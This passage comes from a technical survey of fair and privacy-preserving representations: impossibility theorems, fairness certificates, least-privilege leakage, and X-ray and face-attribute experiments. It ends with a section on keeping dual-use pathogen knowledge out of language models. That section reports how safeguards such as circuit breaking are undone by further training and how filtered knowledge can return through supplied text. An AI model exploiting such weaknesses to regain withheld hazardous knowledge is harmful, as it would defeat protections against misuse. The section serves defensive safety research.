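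Lechner and colleagues proved that this happens with almost any two tasks. If the groups' base rates differ on at least one of them, no representation can both allow perfect predictions on each task and guarantee equalized odds on each, whatever the user does. The exceptions are tasks that always have the same answer or always have opposite answers. (The 2021 paper overlooked the second exception, and the 2022 version corrects this.)

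A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group that would repay and q the share that would do well in the job. If an employer hires by the loan forecast, equalized odds requires the employer to hire the same share u of suitable candidates in both groups, and the same share v of unsuitable ones. In each group, then, p = v + (u − v)q, and subtracting one group from the other gives

p_A − p_B = (u − v)(q_A − q_B).

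A lender could also lend by the job forecast, which gives a second equation with its own shares, u′ and v′:

q_A − q_B = (u′ − v′)(p_A − p_B).

These equations imply that if the base rates differ on either task, they differ on both, and (u − v)(u′ − v′) = 1. Each factor lies between −1 and 1, so each must be 1 or −1. That happens only if the loan forecast picks all of the suitable candidates and none of the others, or all of the others and none of the suitable candidates, so the answers to the two tasks are always the same or always opposite.

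The theorem rules out perfect accuracy on both tasks. Lechner and Ben-David leave to further research how much accuracy a producer can keep by accepting some errors.

Another criterion, predictive rate parity, can fail even with a single task. The repayment rate must be the same in both groups among approved applicants, and also among refused applicants. A lender can approve everybody under any representation, and each group's repayment rate among approved applicants is then its base rate. If the base rates differ, no representation can guarantee predictive rate parity.

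### Why a column cannot be judged alone

A producer cannot always make a representation fair by inspecting each column and dropping the unfair ones. The earlier columns for renting and car ownership are each harmless alone, but together they reveal everyone's group. Lechner and colleagues use the same construction, with eight people, to prove that two features that permit no unfairness separately can permit the maximum unfairness together.

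The rest of the file also matters when the user only wants accuracy. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defaulters, and the basic file identifies 80 in each group. The other 20 look like good payers, who outnumber them, so a lender who wants accuracy approves everyone who looks that way. A record of unpaid rent would identify the remaining 20 in group A, and a record of unpaid phone bills would identify those in group B. The lender approves every good payer with or without these records, so equalized odds depends only on how many defaulters it approves in each group.

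| Added to the file | Defaulters approved by an accurate lender | Gap, accurate lender | Largest gap, malicious lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% of A, 20% of B | 0 points | 0 points |
| Unpaid rent | 0% of A, 20% of B | 20 points | 20 points |
| Unpaid phone bills | 20% of A, 0% of B | 20 points | 20 points |
| Both | 0% of A, 0% of B | 0 points | 20 points |

Adding the rent record creates a gap if the phone record is missing, but closes one if the phone record is present. A malicious lender with both records can still produce a gap by approving people with unpaid rent and refusing those with unpaid phone bills. So the full file is fair when the accurate lender uses it, but not when the malicious one does.

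This example follows Lechner and Ben-David's general proof. The twelve-person example in their paper doesn't work, because the added feature makes the accurate user less fair in both settings. The point matters for rules about single features. "Ban the box" policies, for example, stop employers from using criminal history in hiring, and their effect depends on what else employers know about the applicants.

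### What earlier methods assumed

These theorems don't contradict the many papers that had reported working fair representations. The designers of those representations had data from the population on which they then measured fairness. With that knowledge, demographic parity is possible for every later task, as the clean code shows. For equalized odds, the designers also needed the task labels, so they were no longer building a representation for unknown tasks.

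Lechner and colleagues complain that this assumption often went unstated. Zemel and colleagues, for example, required a random member of each group to have the same chance of mapping to a given prototype, but didn't specify which population that member is drawn from. It could be the applicants to one bank, the residents of a city or everyone in a training set. University applicants differ between institutions, programs and years, and borrowers differ between branches and loan sizes. Lechner and Ben-David therefore want fairness claims to specify the tasks and populations they cover.

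### Certificates for a known population

For a stated population, a producer can try to certify a limit on the parity gap of every possible classifier. McNamara and colleagues proved that this limit is determined by how accurately the best possible guesser can predict the protected attribute from Z. That guesser compares how common a given Z is in each group. With an ordinary neural network, this comparison is impractical to compute because many different records can lead to the same Z, and their probabilities must be added up.

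Balunović and colleagues solved this by using a separate normalizing flow for each group. A normalizing flow is a reversible transformation designed so that one can calculate exactly how it stretches or compresses the data. Suppose incomes in group A are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and those in group B between 0 and 5. Dividing A's incomes by 10 and B's by 5 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so the result no longer reveals the group.

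Reversible encoders can hide S when each group has its own encoder, or flow. An encoded value of 0.6 could be an income of 6 in group A or 3 in group B, and someone who doesn't know the group can't tell which flow to reverse. Cerrato and colleagues proved that one-to-one networks preserve all the information about S, but their proof concerns a single encoder for everyone.

On the Adult data, the flows allowed 84.4% accuracy on the task. The calculated limit on anyone's accuracy at guessing the protected attribute was 61.1%, which corresponds to a parity gap of at most 22 points, and the strongest attack tested reached 59.6%. Three adversarially trained encoders allowed slightly better task accuracy, about 86%, but gave much less protection. An attack identified the attribute 85.2% of the time from the output of one encoder that had held its different training adversaries to 50.0%. On Health,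 a set of medical insurance records, the flows cut one classifier's parity gap from 39 points to 8 and lowered its accuracy by 3.9%.

The 61.1% limit is proven only for the population the researchers estimated from their data. Their theorem allows for errors in that estimate, but the size of those errors is often too hard to calculate. The researchers suggest that regulators could oversee the estimation.

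*FARE* avoids estimating the whole population by limiting Z to a finite number of values, called cells. A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions about their records, and everyone who reaches the same end point gets the same representation. Training selects questions that separate the task labels while keeping the groups mixed. In a six-cell version trained on US census data, one cell holds everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree who works in management, business or science.

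With so few values, the best guesser is easy to describe. It names whichever group is more likely to land in the cell, so its average accuracy is

½ × the sum, over all cells, of the larger group's share.

If group A is spread 50%, 30% and 20% over three cells and group B 40%, 30% and 30%, the larger shares in each cell are 50%, 30% and 30%. These add up to 110%, and someone guessing a person's group from their cell is right half of that, or 55% of the time. No classifier can then have a parity gap above 10 points.

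A producer sees only a sample, so the certificate must allow for chance. The procedure calculates cautious limits for the overall size of each group, the mix of groups in each cell and the average over all cells, using a separate part of the data for each step. It divides a 5% risk of error among the three steps. Small cells weaken the certificate. If a cell holds 1,000 people, half from each group, an ordinary 95% interval for A's true share runs from about 47% to 53%. If it holds 20 people, split the same way, the interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

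A classifier trained on one *FARE* encoder's representation of the Health data, where age was the protected attribute, reached 79.3% accuracy. Its measured parity gap was 26.2 points, and the certified limit was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first classifier, including some trained only for accuracy, but all stayed below 39.1.

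The certificates were less useful for new tasks. The researchers built representations of the Health data and used them to predict five groups of medical conditions not used in training. When they allowed a measured gap of up to 20 points, the certified limits ranged from 48 to 73 points. When they allowed at most 5 points, the certified limit fell to 12 points for three of the tasks, but accuracy on those tasks dropped by about 4 to 5 points.

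Luo and colleagues let the producer choose the limit in advance. Their procedure trains an encoder on 90% of the training data and then trains a guesser on the finished encoder's output, so the guesser doesn't have to adapt to an encoder that is still changing. It uses the remaining 10% to estimate, with a margin for chance, the largest gap that this guesser could reveal. If the estimate exceeds the chosen limit, the procedure doesn't test another encoder, because repeated testing would eventually let one pass by luck.

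The researchers tested limits of 4 to 16 points for gender on Adult and 16 to 48 points for marital status on Californian income data. They also tested gender on Health. They set the confidence level at 90% and ran each experiment 20 times. The measured gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, and the procedure returned a representation in at least 90%. But with only 20 runs, a method that broke its limit 20% of the time would still do this well in about one experiment in five.

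At small limits, Luo and colleagues' representations generally allowed better predictions than *FARE*'s, whose certificates were often several times larger than the gap the producer wanted. But Luo and colleagues' guarantee could fail against a stronger guesser than the one they trained, whereas *FARE* calculates how well the best guesser could do.

Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds under any change in the task labels, since demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels. The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the applicants, so a bank that opens a new branch would need to test the representation again on the people who apply there.

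### Approximate fairness on unknown tasks

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, proved that a representation can guarantee approximate fairness on tasks its producer doesn't know about, by seven criteria at once, including demographic parity and equalized odds. Their conclusion sounds like the opposite of Lechner's, but they make two assumptions that Lechner and colleagues do not: the population stays the same, and users carry out only tasks that can be predicted well from the representation.

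The second assumption helps because each group's distribution over Z is a mixture of its good payers and its defaulters. If Z predicts repayment perfectly, these two parts never overlap. If the whole mixture is also the same in both groups, then each part must be the same too, so every rule satisfies equalized odds as well as parity. But the good payers must then make up the same share of each group, which means the base rates must be equal. The impossibility in the two-task theorem also disappears if base rates are equal on both tasks.

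To cover unequal base rates, Shen and colleagues write α for the largest parity gap that Z permits and β for twice the average error of the best predictor of the label. They proved that unfairness by any of the seven criteria is at most

C × max(α, β),

where C depends on the criterion, the base rates and the relative sizes of the groups. They calculate the exact worst case separately for each criterion.

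That worst-case limit can be too loose to be useful. On Adult, one representation let a strong neural network identify gender with 57.3% average accuracy, which limits the parity gap to 14.6 points if no better guesser exists. The average accuracy of income predictions was only 68.1%. For the gap between the shares of high earners correctly identified among men and women, the guaranteed limit was 100 points, the largest gap possible, while the measured gap was 3.8 points.

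The guarantees were much tighter on artificial photographs in which the protected attribute, an object's color, was unrelated to everything else. The representation predicted the background color with 96.1% accuracy, and for that task the corresponding limit was 10.6 points and the measured gap was 0.4 points.

Shen and colleagues see little harm in a guarantee that leaves out tasks the representation predicts badly, because nobody is likely to use inaccurate predictions. That is reasonable for a lender who wants to be repaid, but a malicious lender doesn't need accurate predictions of repayment and could choose one of the excluded tasks.

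## Why a useful representation reveals more than its task

If a data producer knows the task in advance and the population stays the same, the producer could aim for a representation that serves only that task and reveals nothing else about anyone. Researchers call this least-privilege learning, after a 1975 rule for secure computer systems that gives every program and user only the access their job requires. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language models, within the limits described below, by restricting how much of a model's internal computation each request can use.

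Least privilege would mean hiding much more than race, including attributes that nobody thought to list, such as the identities that Song and Shmatikov's probes found in gender classifiers. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) were the first to formally define this goal for machine learning, and they proved that it conflicts with usefulness under conditions they consider common.

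### What the answer itself reveals

In the running example, a lender who learns who will repay also learns something about each borrower's race. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 700 repaid, including 400 from group A, and 300 defaulted, including 200 from group B. Someone who guesses A for everyone who repaid and B for everyone who defaulted is right about 600 people, or 60%, compared with 50% without this information. This 60% is the task's fundamental leakage about race, and an encoder can't reduce it without making the forecast worse.

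Fundamental leakage can be hard to anticipate. Stadler and colleagues used a collection of face photographs in which the labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so a service that rates attractiveness also gets some information about gender. They thought a provider could not feasibly know every such link, but suggested testing for the most sensitive ones and telling users the results.

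Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals beyond the label. Stadler and colleagues measure it by how much it improves the best possible guess at an attribute S:

inference gain = log₂ (accuracy of guessing S from Z and Y / accuracy of guessing S from Y alone).

If the lender's file contains only a perfect forecast, both accuracies are 60% and the gain for race is zero. If the file also includes race, the gain is log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74. A representation satisfies least privilege at level γ if the gain is at most γ for every attribute.

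If the definition didn't divide by the accuracy from Y alone, it would forbid almost any useful forecast, because someone could name an attribute that matches repayment for 999 people in 1,000 and object that the forecast reveals it.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, had earlier made a similar distinction for attacks on trained models. Imputation means filling in a missing attribute from known correlations, without using the model. They tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records and scored each method on its 100 most confident predictions. With 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was right 62% of the time, and the best attack that used only the model's outputs was right 60% of the time. With 50 records, imputation was right 24% of the time and the best output-only attack 33%, while an attack that read the model's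 internal values reached 50%. A model can therefore supply correlations that a poorly informed attacker lacks, so whether an attribute could have been guessed without the model depends on what the attacker already knows.

### The conflict between usefulness and least privilege

Stadler and colleagues measure usefulness on the same scale, as the logarithm of the factor by which Z improves predictions of the task label over always guessing the most common one. Their theorem assumes that every label has a nonzero probability for every possible record. Under that assumption, any representation with usefulness above γ also has an inference gain above γ for at least one attribute.

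Suppose 100 people apply for loans. Of the 50 with good credit records, 45 will repay, and of the 50 with poor records, 5 will. The encoder releases only the word "good" or "poor". With that word, the lender can predict repayment correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% without it.

By the theorem, some attribute must leak by at least this factor. We can construct one by giving each person a number:

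- Among the 50 who will repay, the 5 with poor records get the number 10, and the other 45 share the numbers 1 to 9, five people to each.
- Among the 50 who will default, the 5 with good records get the number 10, and the other 45 share the numbers 1 to 9 in the same way.

Someone who knows only whether a person repaid guesses the number correctly 10% of the time. If they also see the released word, they can guess 10 for every repayer marked "poor" and 1 for every repayer marked "good", which is right for 10 of the 50 repayers. The same approach works equally well for defaulters, so accuracy doubles from 10% to 20%.

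The general proof uses a formula from *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) for the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any attribute correctly. This factor is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the highest probability with which any record produces that output. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If the encoder gave the wrong word 20% of the time, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

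The task label is itself an attribute, so the lender's improvement can't exceed this sum, which is 1.8 with the accurate encoder and 1.48 with the noisy one. Telling the guesser the label would lower the sum only if the label ruled out some records. When every record can have either label, it rules out none, and the largest leak stays the same.

Least privilege can allow higher accuracy than local differential privacy, which limits how much more likely any output can be for one record than for another. The accurate encoder satisfies least privilege at level 1 and allows 90% accuracy. Under differential privacy at level 1, an output can be at most twice as likely for one record as for another, so the encoder would have to give the wrong word a third of the time, and the lender's accuracy would drop to 63%. Stadler and colleagues proved that any representation that satisfies local differential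 privacy at level ε also satisfies least privilege at level ε, and concluded that least privilege doesn't offer the better accuracy some researchers had hoped for. This doesn't follow, because two requirements can share an upper limit on usefulness without allowing equally useful representations. Least privilege does give weaker protection, because it limits average guessing success and not the risk to each individual.

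### When nothing else has to leak

Perfect least privilege is possible if the record determines the label. For example, if everyone with a good record repays and everyone with a poor record defaults, the encoder can release the label itself, and anyone who already knows the label learns nothing more. But if every label is possible for every record, a representation has zero inference gain for every attribute only if it is unrelated to the record, which makes it useless. Stadler and colleagues left open what is achievable between these cases, when some labels are impossible for some records.

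They expect their assumption to hold where labels are noisy or subjective, such as whether a face is smiling. It also plausibly holds for loans, since even a careful borrower can lose a job. But if the lender is entitled to know only the forecast, and not whether the person eventually repays, then the permitted answer is a fixed function of the record. The producer can release just the forecast and satisfy least privilege exactly. The word "good" in the example would then be the answer and not a leak. However, the lender would receive a finished answer, not a representation it could use to train a better model of its own.

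### Hiding one face attribute and finding another

Stadler and colleagues tested whether ordinary attributes leak too, using 13,143 face photographs and 12 attributes chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the labels. They trained an image network to predict each attribute in turn, then tested how well its last hidden layer, together with the task label, revealed the others. For every task, at least one other attribute had an inference gain larger than the network's gain on the task. For instance, a network trained to detect smiling made it easier to tell whether the person was labelled white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

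Stadler and colleagues then retrained each network with gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute became harder to guess, but in every case another attribute still had a larger gain than the task. They found similar results in other layers, with another network design and on a set of hospital records.

Comparing leakage with the task's own gain is a somewhat odd measure, because the result depends on how common each label is. If always guessing "not smiling" is right 80% of the time and a network is right 88% of the time, the network improves accuracy by a factor of 1.1. Raising accuracy on a balanced attribute from 50% to 56% is a larger improvement, a factor of 1.12, though few people would call it a serious leak. Each face experiment also hid only one attribute, so the results don't show how much would leak from a network trained to hide all 11 others.

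### Does every conceivable attribute matter?

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be as meaningless as the numbers from 1 to 10, which a lender can guess correctly more often without harming anyone. In the same example, the word "good" or "poor" raises the accuracy of guesses about the quality of someone's credit record only from 90% to 100%, a factor of 1.11. Issa and colleagues defined their measure as a maximum over all randomized functions of the input, so it includes attributes constructed only to leak.

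Stadler and colleagues suggested that considering only "efficiently identifiable" attributes might allow a better balance. Roughly, these are attributes for which a feasible computation can pick out the people who have them. Proving anything about this class would need different mathematics, and a producer who adopted it could no longer promise that the representation reveals nothing but the task. The theorem rules out that absolute promise, but it doesn't show that a useful representation must reveal anyone's race or illness.

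### Hidden overall but visible within each label

A producer may want to hide only one named attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers this more modest goal and finds another conflict, between hiding the attribute in the whole population and hiding it among people with the same task label.

If base rates differ between groups, a representation that keeps its linear task signal can be linearly guarded overall or within each label, but not both. Linear guardedness means equal group averages, so any score computed as a weighted sum of the representation's numbers also has the same average in both groups. The conflict follows from the same arithmetic as the one between demographic parity and equalized odds, with average scores in place of approval rates. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B are good payers. If a score is guarded within each label, good payers have the same average score,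 g, in both groups, and defaulters have the same average score, d. The groups' overall averages then differ by 0.2(g − d). Guarding the score overall as well requires g to equal d, but then the score no longer separates good payers from defaulters on average.

The clean code, which marks 350 people in each group "high", shows what happens when a producer chooses to hide race overall. The averages below count "high" as 1 and "low" as 0.

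| | Repaid | Defaulted | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.875 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Group B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The encoder had to treat group B more favorably among both good payers and defaulters to equalize the last column. A lender who later learns who repaid can therefore identify the race of 100 people with certainty, because every good payer marked "low" is from A and every defaulter marked "high" is from B.

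The same conflict applies to the more powerful nonlinear erasers described earlier, which are meant to make Z fully independent of the attribute. If they succeed, and the attribute is associated with the task label, any Z that still carries information about the label must reveal something about the attribute once the label is known.

Equal base rates remove the conflict but do not guarantee safety. Suppose half of each group repays, and Z is a single bit that is 1 for repayers in group A and defaulters in group B, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has a 1, so the bit alone reveals nothing about race. Anyone who also knows whether the person repaid can work out their race every time. (This bit alone doesn't help to predict repayment either.)

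### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The researchers tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. A tube appeared in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung (about 39%) and in 170 of the other 16,041 (about 1%).

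The diagnosis alone is therefore a strong clue to whether an image shows a tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without one. Ranking images by diagnosis gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11)/2, or about 0.886, for detecting tubes, which is the highest possible using only the diagnosis.

The researchers computed representations with RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, and applied LEACE to make the average representation the same for images with and without tubes. They compared this with their own variant, task-conditional LEACE, which finds the difference between the tube and no-tube averages separately for images with and without a collapsed lung, and removes both differences. Fitting the variant requires both labels for each image, but the same fitted formula then applies to every image, so the hospital can use it without knowing the diagnosis.

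If a lender's representation consists only of a perfect repayment forecast, LEACE must delete it, because it averages 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The task-conditional version does not change it, because borrowers with the same outcome, repayment or default, already have the same forecast.

The table gives AUCs on X-rays of patients not used for fitting.

| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
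|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse because it forced images with and without tubes to have the same average score, although collapsed lungs were eight times as common in images with tubes. Collapsed lungs with a tube therefore scored too low, and the AUC for telling them from images with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. The neural network got only slightly worse, so LEACE had mostly hidden the link between tubes and diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it.

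The task-conditional version recovered 76% of the linear classifier's loss, and among images with the same diagnosis, it left tubes about as easy to detect as LEACE did. But neither version did much to stop a nonlinear attacker. Even the linear protection was imperfect on new patients, partly because only about 100 images in each fitting set showed a tube but no collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images they planned to release, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version.

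Another published defense, which subtracts from each representation the part that the protected attribute predicts, increased leakage. With RAD-DINO, it raised a neural network's AUC for detecting tubes within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944, and with another encoder from 0.803 to 0.946. The lender's perfect forecast shows how this can happen. If we subtract each group's average from a forecast of 1 or 0, good payers get 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B, while defaulters get −0.8 and −0.6. Both groups now average zero, but each value occurs in only one group, so it identifies a person's race exactly.

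### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

One pair of medical labels is weak evidence, so the researchers also tested 85 pairs of task and attribute in celebrity photographs, using four general-purpose encoders. Some pairs had almost no association, and the most strongly associated pair was smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit the eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as is mathematically guaranteed. On photographs of new people, neural networks that were not given the task label had an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90.

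Attackers who knew the task label also averaged 0.86 to 0.90 among people with the same label. Measured by how far these scores were above 0.5, 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage survived. Most of it probably survived because LEACE protects only against linear attackers, not because the two kinds of guardedness conflict. For one encoder, CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

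Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly with those strongly associated pairs, where it removed about two thirds of the accuracy loss that came from comparing people in different attribute groups. In the third of pairs with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, as one might expect, since it removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one. Across all 85 pairs, the reduction in accuracy loss was small and not significant by the researchers' preset standard after correction for multiple tests. Conditional leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE.

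A producer can estimate in advance whether the choice matters. The researchers used only the unedited representations to predict how much of this loss LEACE would cause a linear classifier, and their average error was about 0.003 in AUC. For the X-rays, they predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### What an auditor has to measure

After LEACE, an attacker could still detect tubes among X-rays with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Two common audits would have missed this leak. A linear probe on the fitting data scored 0.5, and an attacker not given the diagnosis scored 0.804. Because 0.804 is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone allows, an auditor might conclude that the representation added nothing to the diagnosis. The second audit would also have made the task-conditional version look leakier, at 0.857, because it counts inferences that the diagnosis already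 permits.

An auditor therefore needs to measure how much the task label alone leaks, then test for leakage separately among people with each label. Some attackers should be nonlinear, and all should receive the true label, even if the producer doesn't plan to release it, because a recipient may learn it later. A score above what the label alone allows proves conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out. The auditor should also report the result for each label, since an average can hide one label under which the attribute is easy to detect. Results for small groups will be uncertain. Each X-ray test set, for example, had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

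Accuracy is a poor measure when the attribute is rare. Guessing "no tube" is right for 92.6% of X-rays, and it remains the best guess even for patients with a collapsed lung, because only 39% of their images show a tube. Stadler and colleagues' definition uses accuracy, so by that definition the diagnosis reveals nothing about tubes, even though it raises the probability of one from 1% to 39%.

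## Withholding knowledge from language models by filtering and unlearning

Some knowledge about pathogens is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A developer who wants to keep it out of a language model without making the model worse at the rest of biology has a task like the credit bureau's. The model corresponds to the representation, the unwanted subject to the protected attribute, and the model's other abilities to the permitted task. Testers check for the knowledge by asking the model questions about the subject, or by training it further and seeing how quickly the knowledge returns, rather than by training a probe.

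The comparison is imperfect. Race is a property of each borrower, so an encoder has to hide it again in every new record. A language model's knowledge of virology comes from its training rather than from the question someone types. The model stores that knowledge in its weights (its parameters) and uses it to answer, so knowledge that never gets into the weights doesn't have to be hidden later.

Text about making pathogens more dangerous is a small share of a language model's training data, so a developer can leave most of it out. A lender cannot do the same with records that reveal race, because almost every borrower's record carries traces of it, and discarding those records would leave almost no data.

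The recipient of a language model has more ways to recover removed information than the recipient of a cleaned file. The data processing inequality applies only if the recipient adds no other information, but someone who downloads a model can put the missing information into a prompt or train the model on new text. Even perfect removal does not determine how much effort relearning would take, so researchers measure that effort in training steps, money, or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

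### Leaving documents out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model compiled a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
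2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and let through those it judged harmless, such as ordinary biology.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For most of the training data, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, 8.42% of the total. Their two filtering methods differed only in how they filtered the selected text used in a shorter final phase of training. One again used the blocklist alone and removed 9.36% of documents, while the other added the classifier and removed 4.96%.

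Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but closely related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives the correct one 46% of the time, so a high score may not reflect knowledge. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, the model scored each answer without being shown the others.

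The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes text about the subject. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

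The researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to make the ignorance more durable. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training a filtered model on such documents often raised its scores. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess answers from how the questions were worded.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, while models with circuit breaking mostly did not. The two methods therefore complement each other, but no combination held up when the model was trained further and then given the abstract with the question. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text may not need the model much. A company that runs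 its model on its own computers could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

Filtering seems to be less effective at removing tendencies than knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, while being rude doesn't require precise knowledge. A gender stereotype is probably closer to toxicity, because traces of it appear throughout ordinary text.

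### What developers say they remove

By 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

Anthropic researchers used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They preferred this to removing the knowledge after training, which can leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

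Developers of biological models have said more about what they leave out. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, and a large set of viral proteins from the data for ESM3-open, a protein model (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

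### Filtering individual words

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. The model can learn from those sentences if the developer keeps the document, but dropping it also removes the harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

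A classifier first marked each token as medical or not. In one version of token filtering, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input but were excluded from the training loss. The other version also replaced each medical token in the input with a placeholder. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same drop in medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

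An unfiltered model would need about one 7,000th as much computation as the largest model trained with placeholders to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Both methods became more effective as models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not fall.

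Filtering worked with an imperfect classifier, but when Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter could compensate by removing more text, but this made the model somewhat worse at everything else.

A linear probe could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. This would count as leakage in a fair representation, but it is useful here because a model that recognizes a subject can learn to decline questions about it. After training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to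 separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which is consistent with this explanation.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how slowly a model learns medicine from data with the medical words removed. It does not measure resistance to relearning, because someone who wanted to restore the knowledge would train on medical text.

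### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Every filter has to balance missing hazardous documents against removing harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would then remove 98, along with about 125 harmless ones.

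Shilov and colleagues instead let the model read everything but reserved a few parameters for the unwanted subject. This resembles Klein and Nabi's encoder, which collects a private attribute in one part of the representation so that the developer can discard it. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text that the classifier confidently labels as being on the subject changes only the reserved parameters.
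- For text that it confidently labels as harmless, training switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. A single training run therefore produces two models. Trusted users get the one with the knowledge, and everyone else gets the one without it.

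The method is meant to cope with text that the classifier misses. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialize in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those parameters. The researchers demonstrated this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the finished model had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens.

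In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any level of general ability, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. However, training needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

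With this method, relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 85 million after weak filtering. The main improvement over filtering was therefore that the model kept more of its other knowledge. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer hazardous questions.

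### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it is much cheaper than training a new one. A standard method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It needs a collection of text on the unwanted subject and a collection of other text. Like the methods for hiding an attribute, it minimizes a sum of two losses:

distance from a random vector, on the unwanted subject + λ · distance from the original states, on other text.

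The first loss pushes the model's internal states towards meaningless values when it processes text about the subject. The second keeps its states on other text close to their original values.

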